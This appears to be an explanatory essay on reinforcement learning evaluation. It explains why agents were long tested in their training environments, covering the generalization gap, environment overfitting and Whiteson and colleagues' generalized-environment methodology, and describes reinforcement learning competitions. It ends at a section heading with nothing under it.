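# Why reinforcement learning long tested agents in their training environments, and when separate test environments became informative

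## What it means to train and test a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program chooses actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board and video games or control robots and, more recently, to train language models. It differs from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples paired with the right answers, such as photographs labelled with the animals in them.

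In supervised learning, practitioners are expected to score a model on examples it did not train on. *Cross-validation*, part of the manual for the software library scikit-learn, calls testing a model on its training data "a methodological mistake", because a model that only repeated the labels it had seen would get a perfect score but predict nothing useful about new data. Practitioners therefore hold back part of their data as a test set.

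On the most common benchmarks in reinforcement learning, a program practised a game and researchers then published its score at that same game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, called it "customary to use the same environments for both training and testing". Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported the same of deep reinforcement learning, the part of the field that uses neural networks. Cobbe and several co-authors worked at OpenAI, and the company's announcement of their game CoinRun, also titled *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, likened the custom to "testing on your training set in supervised learning". The announcement adds that people already knew that programs trained this way tend to overfit, which means they learn the details of what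 they practised on instead of skills that carry over.

Whether the two fields made the same mistake depends on what a program trains on and what changes when testing begins. A small maze can illustrate both.

### A maze and its vocabulary

In a simple example, a program searches for a piece of cheese in a maze on a ten-by-ten grid, with walls and a starting square. The *agent* is the program that decides where to move, and the *environment* is the maze and its rules. At each step the agent observes the maze and its own position, then moves one square in one of four directions. Reaching the cheese adds 10 points, and each move subtracts 0.1 points. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends at the cheese or after 100 moves. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives "trips through a maze" as an example of episodes. The *return* is the total reward from one episode. An agent that finds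 the cheese in 30 moves has a return of 10 − 3 = 7, and one that fails to find it in 100 moves has a return of −10.

Such an environment is formally called a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states (here, the squares where the agent can stand), a set of actions, a rule T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Many definitions add a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, but the maze doesn't need one. A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. Learning is the search for a policy with a high expected return.

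Now suppose that a second program draws the mazes. It takes a number, called a seed, and works out from it where the walls, the start and the cheese go. The same seed always produces the same maze, and each maze is called a *level*. The mathematics allows two ways of describing levels. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) treats a whole maze game as one Markov decision process and each level as a different starting state within it. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats each level as its own decision process, with the seed as a "context" that stays fixed during an episode and may change between episodes. An agent that meets a new maze is in the same environment with a new starting state on the first view, but in a new environment on the second. Counting every level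 as a separate environment makes it easier to keep track of what an agent has practised on.

### Three tests of the same agent

Suppose the agent has trained until it reaches the cheese quickly. The simplest test is to run **new episodes in the same maze** and average the returns. The average measures how well the agent has learned that maze, but we can't tell from it whether the agent responds to the walls or has learned a fixed sequence of moves that works there. If nothing in the maze is random and the policy always picks the same action in the same state, every test episode will be identical.

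A random starting square makes the test a little harder, since the agent may land on squares it rarely visited in training. Some authors call success at this "generalization" too. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses "base generalization" for how well an algorithm handles unseen states of a single decision process after limited practice. However, the walls are still the ones the agent trained on. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot learning, similarly notes that new episodes with the same kitchen, objects and cameras do not show that a robot can manage in any other conditions.

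A more demanding test uses **new mazes from the same generator**. The designer trains the agent on the mazes from seeds 1 to 200, say, and tests it on mazes from other seeds, which are called *held-out* environments. If the agent does no further learning during the test, researchers call it a *zero-shot* test. Zhang, Vinyals and their co-authors ran this test on grid mazes in which an agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and fixed the highest possible return at 2.1 for every maze. Training returns reached the optimum in every condition, so nobody could have used them to tell which agents would do well on new mazes. Returns on held-out mazes rose with the number of training levels, and the agents trained on only ten levels did badly on all the maze types.

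The designer can also change the generator and test the agent on mazes of a different kind. In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the cheese was in the upper right corner of every training maze. When the experimenters then placed it at random, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner had earned the same reward during training. New mazes from the original generator would not have exposed the difference, because the cheese would still have been in the corner.

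Packer and colleagues set up a similar series for control problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. One version of each problem kept the physical parameters at their default values, another drew them at random from a range around the defaults, and an "extreme" version drew them from outside that range. Standard algorithms trained on varied parameters did fairly well on new values from within the training range and worse on values outside it. Kirk and colleagues similarly divide the field by whether the test environments are identical to the training ones, come from the same distribution, or come from a different one. A different distribution can depart from the training one in many ways, such as larger mazes, new colours or a new goal, so success on one such change is weak evidence of success on the others.

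Researchers usually used the simplest of these tests, new episodes in the same environment. Kirk and colleagues name the two benchmarks that much of the field relied on, Atari console games and simulated bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In both, researchers evaluated a policy in exactly the environment where they had trained it.

### The generalization gap

The usual measure of how much an agent loses when it leaves its training environments is the *generalization gap*. For a policy π,

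gap(π) = average return of π on the training environments − average return of π on the held-out environments.

Supervised learning uses the same measure but reverses the subtraction, because it counts errors, and fewer are better. In practice, both averages are estimated from samples. For example, in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) varied the number of training seeds and always tested on 100 other seeds.

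Suppose a policy trained on 200 mazes has an average return of 7 on those mazes and 1 on 500 held-out mazes, where it often gets lost. The gap is 7 − 1 = 6. Under the customary protocol, the test mazes are the training mazes, so the same policy would score 7 and its gap would be zero. Under this protocol the gap is zero by definition for any policy, however narrow, because both averages estimate the same quantity.

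Agents can score much lower in new environments than in the ones they trained in. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 1,000 randomly generated mazes, the agents scored 92.09 on those mazes and 68.13 on new ones.

A small gap does not show that an agent performs well. An agent that walks into a wall until time runs out has a return of −10 in every maze, and so a gap of zero. For this reason, researchers also need to compare test scores with the random floor, the return of an agent that picks its actions at random. The gap also misleads if the held-out levels are harder or easier than the training levels. Kirk and colleagues recommend looking first at performance on the test environments and using the gap as a supplement. They do describe a case where the gap might decide the choice between two algorithms, in which A does better than B on held-out levels but has a much larger gap. Someone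 who wants the highest expected score would choose A, but someone who needs an agent to perform in use much as it did in training might still prefer B.

### Policies that do not transfer, and algorithms tuned to one problem

The gap describes a policy, which is the product of learning. But reinforcement learning researchers often want to show that an *algorithm*, the procedure that produces policies, is good. An algorithm can also be too specialized, and detecting this requires a different test.

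In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) distinguished two kinds of overfitting. In *data overfitting*, the learned function or policy fits a particular set of data so closely that it fails on fresh data from the same source. In *environment overfitting*, the designer fits the learning algorithm so closely to the evaluation environment that the algorithm does worse in other environments it was meant for.

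Environment overfitting can happen without any bad intent, as the maze shows. Suppose a designer wants an algorithm that can learn mazes in general, but develops it on only one. The designer tries forty learning rates and several ways of describing the agent's position, then keeps the combination that finds the cheese soonest. Those settings may suit that maze's long corridors but work poorly in a maze full of dead ends. The published score then reflects the designer's knowledge of one maze as well as the algorithm's ability to learn. Whiteson and colleagues give an extreme example from Mountain Car, a standard exercise whose best policy is well known. An "algorithm" with that policy built in will beat every competitor that has to learn.

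An experimenter can test whether a policy transfers by freezing it and running it in new environments. To test whether an algorithm is too specialized, the experimenter lets it learn from scratch in environments that weren't used to design it, and scores the result. The two tests can give opposite results. DQN, for example, is an algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained it on the default version of the Atari game Space Invaders, then tested the policy on a variant in which the player's shields slide from side to side. The policy averaged 258.9 points. When they trained DQN from scratch on the variant for the same number of frames, it averaged 753.6. DQN could learn the variant, but what it had learned in the default game was of limited use there.

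Whiteson and colleagues thought that data overfitting was typically not a concern in reinforcement learning, since a simulator can supply unlimited fresh data. Yet policies overfitted badly in the experiments of 2018 and 2019. The two are compatible because they concern different sources of data. Fresh episodes in one maze protect adequately against overfitting if the agent only has to master that maze. But if the agent trains on 200 mazes and has to handle any maze the generator can produce, those 200 are a sample, like a supervised training set, and the agent can memorize them.

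Testing an agent where it trained is therefore sometimes appropriate. *ToyBox* (2018), which introduced modified Atari games for testing agents, defends the practice for an agent that will only work in its training environment, but calls for more than this when researchers claim that an agent can generalize or reason. Whiteson and colleagues describe the issue using a *target distribution*, the range of environments in which a method is supposed to work. Tailoring a method to that range is called *fitting* and is desirable, while *overfitting* is tailoring it to the evaluation at the expense of the range. The problem with a score from a single game is that readers usually take it as evidence about a wider range, which the paper may never have specified.

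Held-out levels do not remove the risk of environment overfitting, because a designer can tune an algorithm to one game by watching its held-out scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises using separate distributions of environments for training, validation and the final test. This practice is far from settled. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that the field has no standard method for tuning an algorithm on one set of environments before using it in another. The supervised counterpart is cross-validation, in which settings are chosen on some portions of the data and checked on others. *Building2Building* (2026), which introduced a benchmark, repeats the warning that years of evaluation on the same problems may fit algorithms to those problems.

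Two questions remain. The first is why reinforcement learning kept testing agents in their training environments when supervised learning already used separate test data and critics within reinforcement learning had described the danger by 2011. The second is what had to be true before separate test environments could be informative. Drawing another maze is easy, but an agent's failure in it is informative only if the agent could solve the mazes it trained on.

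## Why an agent that gathers its own data seemed to need no test set

Researchers long tested agents in their training environments partly because of how they posed the learning problem. In *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) defined the agent's job as finding a policy that earns as much reward as possible over the long run in the environment it is connected to. They assumed that this environment is stationary, meaning that the probabilities of its transitions and rewards never change. They conceded in a footnote that this assumption "may be disappointing", since changing environments are one reason for building learning systems, but there was very little theory for such environments.

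The mathematics also concerns a single environment. If we ignore the time limit in the maze, the best policy satisfies the *Bellman optimality equation*:

V\*(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ], where the sum runs over next states s′.

Here V\*(s) is the highest expected reward that an agent can still collect from square s, and r(s, a) is the immediate reward. An agent that knows V\* acts optimally by always choosing the action that attains the maximum. Every term is specific to one maze, because T describes that maze's walls and r depends on where its cheese is. A policy that satisfies the equation has solved the problem completely, even if it would do badly in another maze.

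Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, trace the norm of freezing an agent after training partly to this formalism, since an agent that has found the optimal policy has nothing left to learn. It is natural to infer that the formalism also made separate test environments seem unnecessary, but their claim is only about why agents stop learning.

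### The fresh-data argument

A supervised model needs a test set because it can fit chance patterns in its finite training sample. An agent in a simulator seems to avoid this problem. It generates its own data by acting, and the simulator can run as many further episodes as anyone wants, so new episodes seem to serve as a test set. For example, a researcher can train an agent in a maze, freeze its policy and run 100 new episodes. If these episodes are independent draws from the environment, their average return is an unbiased estimate of the policy's expected return there. The standard error is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the returns and n is the number of episodes. If σ is 2, 100 episodes give a standard error of 0.2.

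Whiteson and colleagues claimed that data overfitting is typically not a concern, mainly because reinforcement learning is interactive, so evaluators cannot use a fixed data set. Suppose a researcher has saved 1,000 episodes of an agent that always turned left at the first junction, and a new agent turns right. The recordings don't show what happens after a right turn, so the researcher has to let the new agent play. That produces new data, so the researcher doesn't need to set any aside beforehand.

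*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* goes further, arguing that an agent that learns throughout its use has no separate training phase and no body of training data to divide. The experimenter is evaluating a learning algorithm rather than a finished model, and so must let the algorithm learn to see how well it performs.

Whiteson and colleagues made their claim about *online* learning, in which the agent collects data as it learns. They left aside *batch* learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed record of past experience and can overfit it much as a supervised model can overfit its training data. The claim also relies on a simulator, because a physical robot wears out and cannot run unlimited fresh episodes.

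### When new episodes repeat old ones

New episodes from a simulator are informative only if they differ from earlier ones. The differences can come from the starting state, the environment's responses or the policy's own choices, and some popular benchmarks had little randomness in any of these. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that in the original version of the standard software for testing agents on Atari games, each game always started in the same state, and the state and action together fully determined what happened next. With a deterministic policy, the formula above then gives a standard error of zero for 100 test episodes, but only because the episodes are identical. An agent can even score well in such a game by memorizing a sequence of actions.

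Classic control problems differed in how much their trials varied. Sutton (1996), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on several. In "puddle world", an agent crosses a square area while avoiding two puddles that carry a penalty. Each trial began at a random position, and small random disturbances affected every move. In the "acrobot" task, a two-link robot swings itself up like a gymnast on a high bar. Every trial began with both joint angles at zero, the equations of motion had no random term, and Sutton switched random exploration off. The trials still differed during training because the agent was learning. If Sutton had frozen the policy, each new trial would have repeated the last, apart from any random choices between equally valued actions.

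Randomness does not fully solve the problem, because the policy also determines which states the agent visits. Suppose the maze agent settles early on a route of 30 moves, which touches at most 31 squares. Most of the later training data and all of the test data then come from those squares. If the simulator sometimes pushes the agent sideways, the episodes will differ but stay close to the route. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that poor exploration can restrict the evidence available for later learning. It also restricts the evidence available to a tester, because a policy largely selects the situations in which it is tested, whereas a supervised model has no influence over which examples are in its test set. The average return is still a correct estimate for the usual starting square, but it provides very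 little information about the rest of the maze.

The larger difficulty is that the simulator supplies no other mazes. Whiteson and colleagues argued that a method is normally meant for more than one environment. A learning agent uses data to reduce its uncertainty about its environment. If there is only one possible environment and the designer knows it, there is no such uncertainty to reduce, and the designer could compute a policy by planning. Chance events such as die rolls may remain, but no amount of data can help predict them.

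This argument is a little too strong, because a designer may know the rules of a game exactly and still be unable to compute the best policy when the game has too many states to list. Learning is then a way to find a good approximate solution to a single known problem. Much of the research of the 1990s was about this difficulty.

### Generalization across the states of one problem

The word "generalization" was common in reinforcement learning long before researchers regularly tested agents on new levels, but it usually had the narrower meaning of generalizing across states within a single environment. The simplest algorithms store a separate value for every state in a table, which is impractical for a large problem and impossible for a continuous one, such as a car whose position and speed can take any value in a range. A table also wastes experience, because what the agent learns in one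 state isn't applied to similar states. Kaelbling and colleagues used "generalization" for techniques that store knowledge compactly and transfer it between similar states and actions in the same environment.

Boyan and Moore (1995), in a paper also titled *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how badly this could fail. One of their problems was a square with the goal in the upper right corner, where each step had length 0.05 and cost 0.5. The lowest possible cost from a point (x, y) is 20 − 10x − 10y, so the correct costs form a sloping plane. They sampled 256 states and used *value iteration*, which repeatedly replaces the estimated cost at each state with the cost of the best next step plus the estimated cost from where that step leads. After each round, they fitted a smooth function to the estimates instead of keeping them in a table.

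With a quadratic function the procedure never settled, even though the right answer was a plane, which a quadratic can represent. The quadratic could not match the estimates from the early rounds, which were flat over most of the square and dropped towards zero near the goal. The best fit put the cost too low in the corner farthest from the goal. In the next round, stepping away from the goal therefore appeared to reduce the cost from nearby states, which lowered the estimates there again. The errors grew with each round, and the resulting policy led away from the goal.

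Sutton replied with positive results on the same problems, using a method that generalizes only locally. It covers the state space with several overlapping grids and adds up one stored number from each grid to get a value. Puddle world used five grids of 5 × 5 cells, so 125 numbers for each action represented the values of infinitely many positions. When the agent adjusts the numbers for one position, it also changes the values of positions in the same cells, but not those of distant ones. Sutton's agents also learned from the states they passed through, whereas Boyan and Moore had used a fixed sample of states. Kaelbling and colleagues noted that Sutton had changed four aspects of the experiments at once, including small details of the tasks, so it was unclear which change mattered most.

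In this older literature, an agent generalized if it did well in parts of a problem where it had little or no experience. Researchers can check this without a second environment by starting the agent from random states, or by comparing its estimates with the true values when those are known. The later experiments on new mazes and game levels test something else, but because both use the word "generalization", the older work can seem to have tested it already.

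### Scoring an agent while it learns

Sutton's comparisons had no test phase. To compare settings on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, he averaged the number of steps per trial over the first 20 trials and then over 30 separate runs, so the score included the agent's early mistakes.

There is a principled case for this. Kaelbling and colleagues listed it as a difference from supervised learning that evaluation "is often concurrent with learning". One standard theory of supervised learning assumes a learning period in which mistakes do not count, followed by a performance period in which they do. They considered that usually inappropriate for an agent with a long existence in a complex environment, which bears the cost of its mistakes whenever it makes them. A more suitable measure, in their view, was *regret*, the expected reward an agent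 loses by having to learn instead of behaving optimally from the beginning:

regret after N episodes = N × (best possible expected return) − (sum of the expected returns in the N episodes).

Suppose the best possible return in the maze is 8. Agent A explores for 50 episodes at a return of −10 each and then earns 8 in each of the next 50. Its regret is 50 × 18 = 900. Agent B earns 4 in each of the first 50 episodes and 7 in each of the next 50, for a regret of 50 × 4 + 50 × 1 = 250. A would score higher in a test after training because its final policy is better, but someone who also counted the reward lost during learning would prefer B. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same distinction between *online returns*, which the agent earns while learning, and *offline returns*, which are measured by pausing learning to test the current policy. The two can produce similar-looking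 graphs, but only online returns penalize an agent for exploring too much.

Machado and colleagues applied this reasoning to Atari games in 2017. They examined how well existing evaluation methods measured what they called a traditional goal of the field, that agents should continually improve as they gain experience. Many papers trained an agent for a fixed period and then tested it with learning switched off. An agent could do well on that measure by exploring and playing badly throughout training, then using what it had learned only when the test began. DQN's developers had instead tested the policy at intervals and reported the best version. This conceals instability, and the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be partly luck, so the chosen policy needs a second, independent evaluation. Averaging over the whole learning curve avoids a separate test phase but can hide a late collapse.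 In Centipede, one algorithm reached a high score early and then lost most of it, while DQN's scores were much lower but steadier. Averaging over the whole curve made the first algorithm look far better.

Machado and colleagues proposed reporting the average return of the last k training episodes:

score = (1/k) × (G₍N−k+1₎ + … + G₍N₎), where Gᵢ is the return in episode i and N is the number of the last episode.

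In their own benchmark results, k was 100, and they reported the score after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames of play. The score at the end of training would also favour agent A over agent B, because it ignores everything before the last k episodes, but the earlier scores would show the long period in which A earned nothing.

This measure is a sensible way to check whether an agent learns steadily and keeps what it has learned. It doesn't show how the agent would perform in other environments, since every episode it covers is a training episode. Machado and colleagues recommended it as one part of a protocol that also included adding randomness to the games and choosing hyperparameters on one set of games before evaluating on others.

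### How far continual learning defends the custom

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. If an agent will keep learning in use, a test with learning switched off measures how it performs in a situation that will never arise. This seems to justify the old custom of reporting scores from training.

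The justification works well for some commercial systems. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, a program that suggests a developer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. A new version, trained on whether developers accepted earlier suggestions, goes out every hour and a half to two hours. Developers keep writing new code, and the program makes each suggestion before it can be trained on the developer's response, so the acceptance rate during training measures performance on new data. After this kind of training, the program showed 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

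An Atari game does not provide new situations in this way. Agents trained for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play, but each episode in the original software restarted the same game from the same state. The training score shows continual improvement at one fixed task, a much weaker achievement than adapting to a changing world.

Advocates of continual learning have themselves criticized such benchmarks. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, identify four foundations of traditional reinforcement learning that hinder continual learning: the Markov decision process, the focus on optimal policies, the expected sum of rewards as the main measure, and episodic benchmarks. They argue that these foundations support one another, so it is hard to rethink any one alone. Meinert and colleagues object to resets, which let an agent sample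 the same situation repeatedly from a controlled start and can undo damage that would otherwise last. They also object to tuning hyperparameters over complete training runs, because this gives the designer information that an agent that learns only once, without restarting, could not have. Continual learning therefore gives a reason to score agents while they learn, but little reason to do so in a single game that never changes.

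### When training and use coincide

Sometimes an agent trains in the same environment where it will be used. Whiteson and colleagues accepted that a score can matter in its own right when the evaluation setting exactly matches a real-world problem. Board games come close to such a match because their rules are fixed. Behdin and colleagues cite a checkers program that has provably solved the game, so further learning could not improve its results. They also mention TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program that learned by playing against itself and did not learn during competition. Such a program does not need to handle unfamiliar rules, and the dice expose it to a wide variety of positions.

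Even in a board game, though, the opponent is part of the environment. The next position the program faces depends on both its own move and the opponent's reply, so a new opponent changes the transition probabilities. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this effect in a game with a known solution. An attacker has pieces on a ladder of levels numbered 0 to K. Each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two groups, the defender destroys one, and the surviving pieces move up a level. The attacker wins if any piece reaches level K.

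The defender can play perfectly by giving a piece at level i a weight of 2^−(K−i), where K is the top level, and always destroying the heavier group. A piece at the top weighs 1, a piece one level below weighs 1/2, and so on. The surviving group has at most half of the total weight, and its weight doubles when the pieces move up, so the total never increases. If the total starts below 1, the attacker cannot get a piece to the top.

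Raghu and colleagues started games at a total weight of 0.95, so a perfect defender would always win. They trained defenders against an attacker that played optimally, and the defenders did well. They then tested the same defenders, under the same rules, against a different attacking strategy that should have been easier to beat, and performance dropped considerably. The defenders had learned to beat one opponent without learning the general rule, and new games against that opponent would not have exposed this.

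A physical machine can also drift away from the conditions it was trained in. Behdin and colleagues point out that even when an industrial arm repeats one movement, its joints wear and its accuracy declines. For policies trained in simulation, the real machine differs from the simulated one from the start, because friction and mass are hard to model precisely.

Testing an agent in its training environment is therefore correct only under fairly narrow conditions. The test must have the same rules, starting states and opponents that the agent will meet in use, and its episodes must vary as much as real ones will. If the agent will stop learning before use, the right score is the average return of its frozen policy over new episodes; if it will keep learning, the score should include its performance while it learns. Either result supports a claim about that environment alone.

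Most research benchmarks did not meet these conditions, because nobody needed the policies themselves. As Whiteson and colleagues observed, a policy for Mountain Car has little practical use, and testing an algorithm on new episodes of Mountain Car, however many, could not show that it would be useful elsewhere.

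## Early attempts to keep test problems from the designer

Researchers proposed held-out testing for reinforcement learning well before 2018, but mainly as a check on an algorithm's designer rather than on the policies the algorithm learned. In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009) objected to the common practice of tuning an algorithm by trial and error for each test problem, then reporting the score of the best version. Readers could not see how much work the tuning had taken, or how the algorithm would do on a similar problem without it.

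### An algorithm that already contains the answer

An extreme example of designing for the test problem is a Mountain Car "algorithm" with the best policy already built in. It uses that policy from the first episode, so an algorithm that has to learn cannot match it, because learning wastes steps in the early episodes. Yet the built-in "algorithm" cannot learn and would fail at almost any other task.

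The evaluator has to change the environment to expose the trick. More test episodes would not reveal it, and scoring agents while they learn would widen the algorithm's lead, because competitors that do not use the trick lose points by exploring.

Environment overfitting is usually less blatant. Whiteson and his co-authors counted each combination of design choices, such as the learning rate, initial value estimates and exploration rule, as a separate algorithm, so a designer who tunes these settings on one maze is searching through many algorithms. The learning curve of the chosen algorithm includes none of the experience used in that search.

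In 2011 Whiteson and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning is especially vulnerable to designers overfitting their algorithms to the test problems. In supervised learning, a designer usually has a limited data set and can't be sure what distribution it came from, so it is safer to submit a method that works for many distributions. But a designer with a simulator can keep experimenting until little of that uncertainty is left. The unlimited fresh data that seemed to make a test set unnecessary therefore makes this overfitting easier.

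If a supervised method needs new settings for every problem, finding them mostly takes computing time, but a reinforcement learning agent that learns in use loses reward each time someone tries a bad setting. Whiteson and colleagues argued in 2009 that a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs this tuning has failed in a fundamental way, because its purpose was to learn efficiently in an unknown environment.

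They modelled the designer as self-interested because an evaluation that withstands deliberate manipulation also protects honest designers from their own unnoticed bias. They did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they accepted that results from a single environment can be meaningful if designers ignore what they know about it. However, nobody, including the designer, can be certain that this has happened. They credited Falkenauer, who wrote about "method overfitting" in 1998, with identifying the problem first.

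### Open, secret and meta-generalized tests

The remedy that Whiteson and colleagues proposed was to evaluate algorithms on a *generalized environment*, G = (Θ, μ). Θ is a set of environments, each a Markov decision process, and μ gives the probability of drawing each one. One example is a simulated helicopter that has to hover near a fixed point in an unknown wind. Every wind defines a different environment, because the same movement of the controls has a different effect. If we summarize by averaging, the score of an algorithm A is

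score(A) = average of S(A, θ) over environments θ drawn from μ,

where S(A, θ) is the reward that A earns when it starts learning in θ. A zero-shot test would put a fixed policy π in place of A.

They described three ways to run such an evaluation. In the *open* methodology, the designer knows G and can draw any number of environments from it for tuning, and the evaluator draws new ones for the test. The designer can still prepare for the range of winds but can't know which wind the helicopter will meet, so building in the ideal policy for one wind is a poor strategy. Testing on new environments protects against both data overfitting and environment overfitting.

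The open methodology works well if G matches the conditions in which people will use the algorithm, but often they know those conditions only roughly. If real winds are gustier than the simulated ones, an algorithm fitted closely to G can still do badly in practice, which the paper calls *uncertainty overfitting*. The *secret* methodology guards against this by hiding G from the designer, who tunes the algorithm on a fixed sample of environments. The evaluator then tests it on a different sample. To do well, the algorithm has to suit any distribution that could plausibly have produced the tuning sample. The evaluator does not need to write down G if someone can supply enough example environments.

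If the test environments are secret, designers cannot run the evaluation themselves. A trusted third party must run it, and the environments must stay hidden for as long as anyone wants to compare new algorithms with old ones. Whiteson and colleagues thought this was feasible for a competition but probably not for measuring progress over several years, for which they recommended the open version.

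The *meta-generalized* methodology avoids this trade-off by having the evaluator draw a generalized environment at random, then draw a series of environments from it. For the helicopter, this could mean drawing a climate and then a series of winds typical of that climate. The designer may know the whole procedure but does not know which climate will come up. The two draws must stay separate because an agent can use the early winds to learn what to expect from later ones in the same climate. The method protects against uncertainty overfitting without keeping the procedure secret, but it may need too many trials to be practical.

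### An experiment with unknown ranges

Whiteson and colleagues used a weakness of tile coding to show that such an evaluation could reveal something new. Tile coding is the method of overlapping grids that Sutton had used in 1996. In a simple version, the designer has to specify the range that the grids cover. Suppose that positions run from 0 to 10 in one environment and from 0 to 1,000 in another. If a grid of eight cells covers both ranges, each cell is 125 units wide, so all positions in the smaller environment fall into one cell and the agent can't tell them apart.

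They wrote a version that finds the range automatically. It spreads its cells over the values observed so far. When a value falls outside that range, it stretches the grid and moves each stored number to the new cell that covers the centre of the old one, averaging any numbers that land in the same cell. This ability has no visible benefit on a single benchmark, because the designer can find the range by experiment and enter it by hand.

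The experiment used variants of Mountain Car, Acrobot and Puddle World. Each variant had its own amount of random disturbance and began its episodes either in a fixed state or in random ones. A randomly chosen series of transformations also rescaled, shifted, inverted or bent the numbers that the agent observed. Three families of agents competed:

- The adaptive agents had no information about the range and adjusted their grids as they learned.
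- The baseline agents used one fixed range, just wide enough to cover every environment in the experiment.
- The "cheater" agents received the exact range for each environment.

For each family, the experimenters tried 3,024 configurations, covering every combination of seven learning rates, nine values of a parameter that spreads credit over earlier steps, four numbers of grids, four grid resolutions and three grid layouts. Each configuration had one trial of 70,000 steps in each of 25 tuning environments, for a total of 75,600 trials per family on each of the three problems. The configuration with the highest average reward per episode then had one trial in each of 100 new environments, because its tuning score, as the best of 3,024, would probably have been too high an estimate of its performance.

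The baseline agents did poorly on all three problems because their range was often much too wide. The adaptive agents did significantly better and roughly matched the cheaters, although they had to discover the range themselves. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledged designing the distribution of environments to favour the adaptive method, so the result is not good evidence that range adaptation is useful in practice. It does show that testing on many environments can detect a kind of adaptability that testing on one would miss.

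All the agents kept their settings from the tuning phase but learned a new policy from scratch in each of the 100 test environments. A frozen policy would have been of little use, because a high reading might mean that the car was far to the right in one environment and far to the left in another. The experiment tested whether a learning procedure worked in environments it had not been tuned for, and did not measure how far a trained policy transfers.

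Using many environments also raised the question of how to combine their scores. The scale of rewards is arbitrary, but it can change which agent has the better average. Suppose agent X scores −100 in Mountain Car and −40 in Puddle World, while agent Y scores −120 and −30. X has the better average, −70 against −75. If the designer of Puddle World had made every reward ten times larger, the averages would be −250 and −210, and Y would be ahead without either agent behaving differently.

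Whiteson and colleagues suggested instead estimating the probability that one agent outscores the other in a randomly drawn environment. Using this measure rather than the average made little difference within each of the three problems. When they pooled all three, the adaptive agent with the best average did significantly worse on the pairwise measure than another adaptive agent, which they had chosen through pairwise comparisons.

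### Competitions with hidden winds

The idea of a generalized environment came from a series of competitions. *The First Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition* (White) announced a workshop for December 2006 that would reuse the evaluation software of earlier contests, with similar problems and several new events. *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* (Whiteson, Tanner and White, 2010) describes the next competition, which had six problems and evaluation frameworks fundamentally redesigned to encourage robust learning methods in a way that previous frameworks had not. The organizers wanted entries that learned during the test, rather than programs with a built-in solution to one known problem.

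In the helicopter event, a crash brought an enormous penalty, and the wind could blow at up to 5 metres per second in either direction along each of two axes. Competitors received ten sample environments. The organizers then ran each entry for 1,000 episodes in each of 15 other environments, and all the reward it earned during these episodes counted towards its score. They did not reveal how they had generated the winds until afterwards, so the event put the secret methodology into practice. The Tetris event had a similar division. After the competition, Tanner (2008) released the hidden software in *First Dump of the Secret Code*, where the discussion lists environments 0 to 14 for a "proving" stage and 50 to 64 for testing.

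The winning helicopter entry did less learning during the test than one might expect from the organizers' aims. Its designers had evolved ten neural-network policies in advance, one for each sample wind. In each test environment, the program adapted to the new wind only by flying each policy for one episode and keeping the best for the remaining 990.

The same team also tested the individual policies in winds they had not trained in. Policies with a simple network often crashed. Those with a more elaborate network, designed by human experts, never crashed in the ten sample environments, but their average performance was about ten times worse than in the wind they had trained in. This resembled the later generalization experiments, because the team froze each policy and compared its returns in familiar and unfamiliar environments. But it was a side study, and the competition ranked entries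 that were free to adapt.

In 2009 the organizers made the wind vary over time. The team's new entry did best in 19 of the 20 test environments but crashed in the last and finished second. The program had detected the danger and switched to a backup policy, which failed to recover. The backup had seemed safe in the sample environments, which the team later concluded were misleadingly easy. A secret test is supposed to expose this kind of mistake, but a result from only 20 environments depends partly on chance. In the team's later runs, the crash rate was about 1%. At that rate, the chance of at least one crash in 20 runs is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

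In *The Reinforcement Learning Competition 2014*, Dimitrakakis, Li and Tziortziotis (2014) wrote that the competition aimed to encourage very general agents and provide unbiased evaluation of algorithms.

### Five Atari games for tuning and fifty for testing

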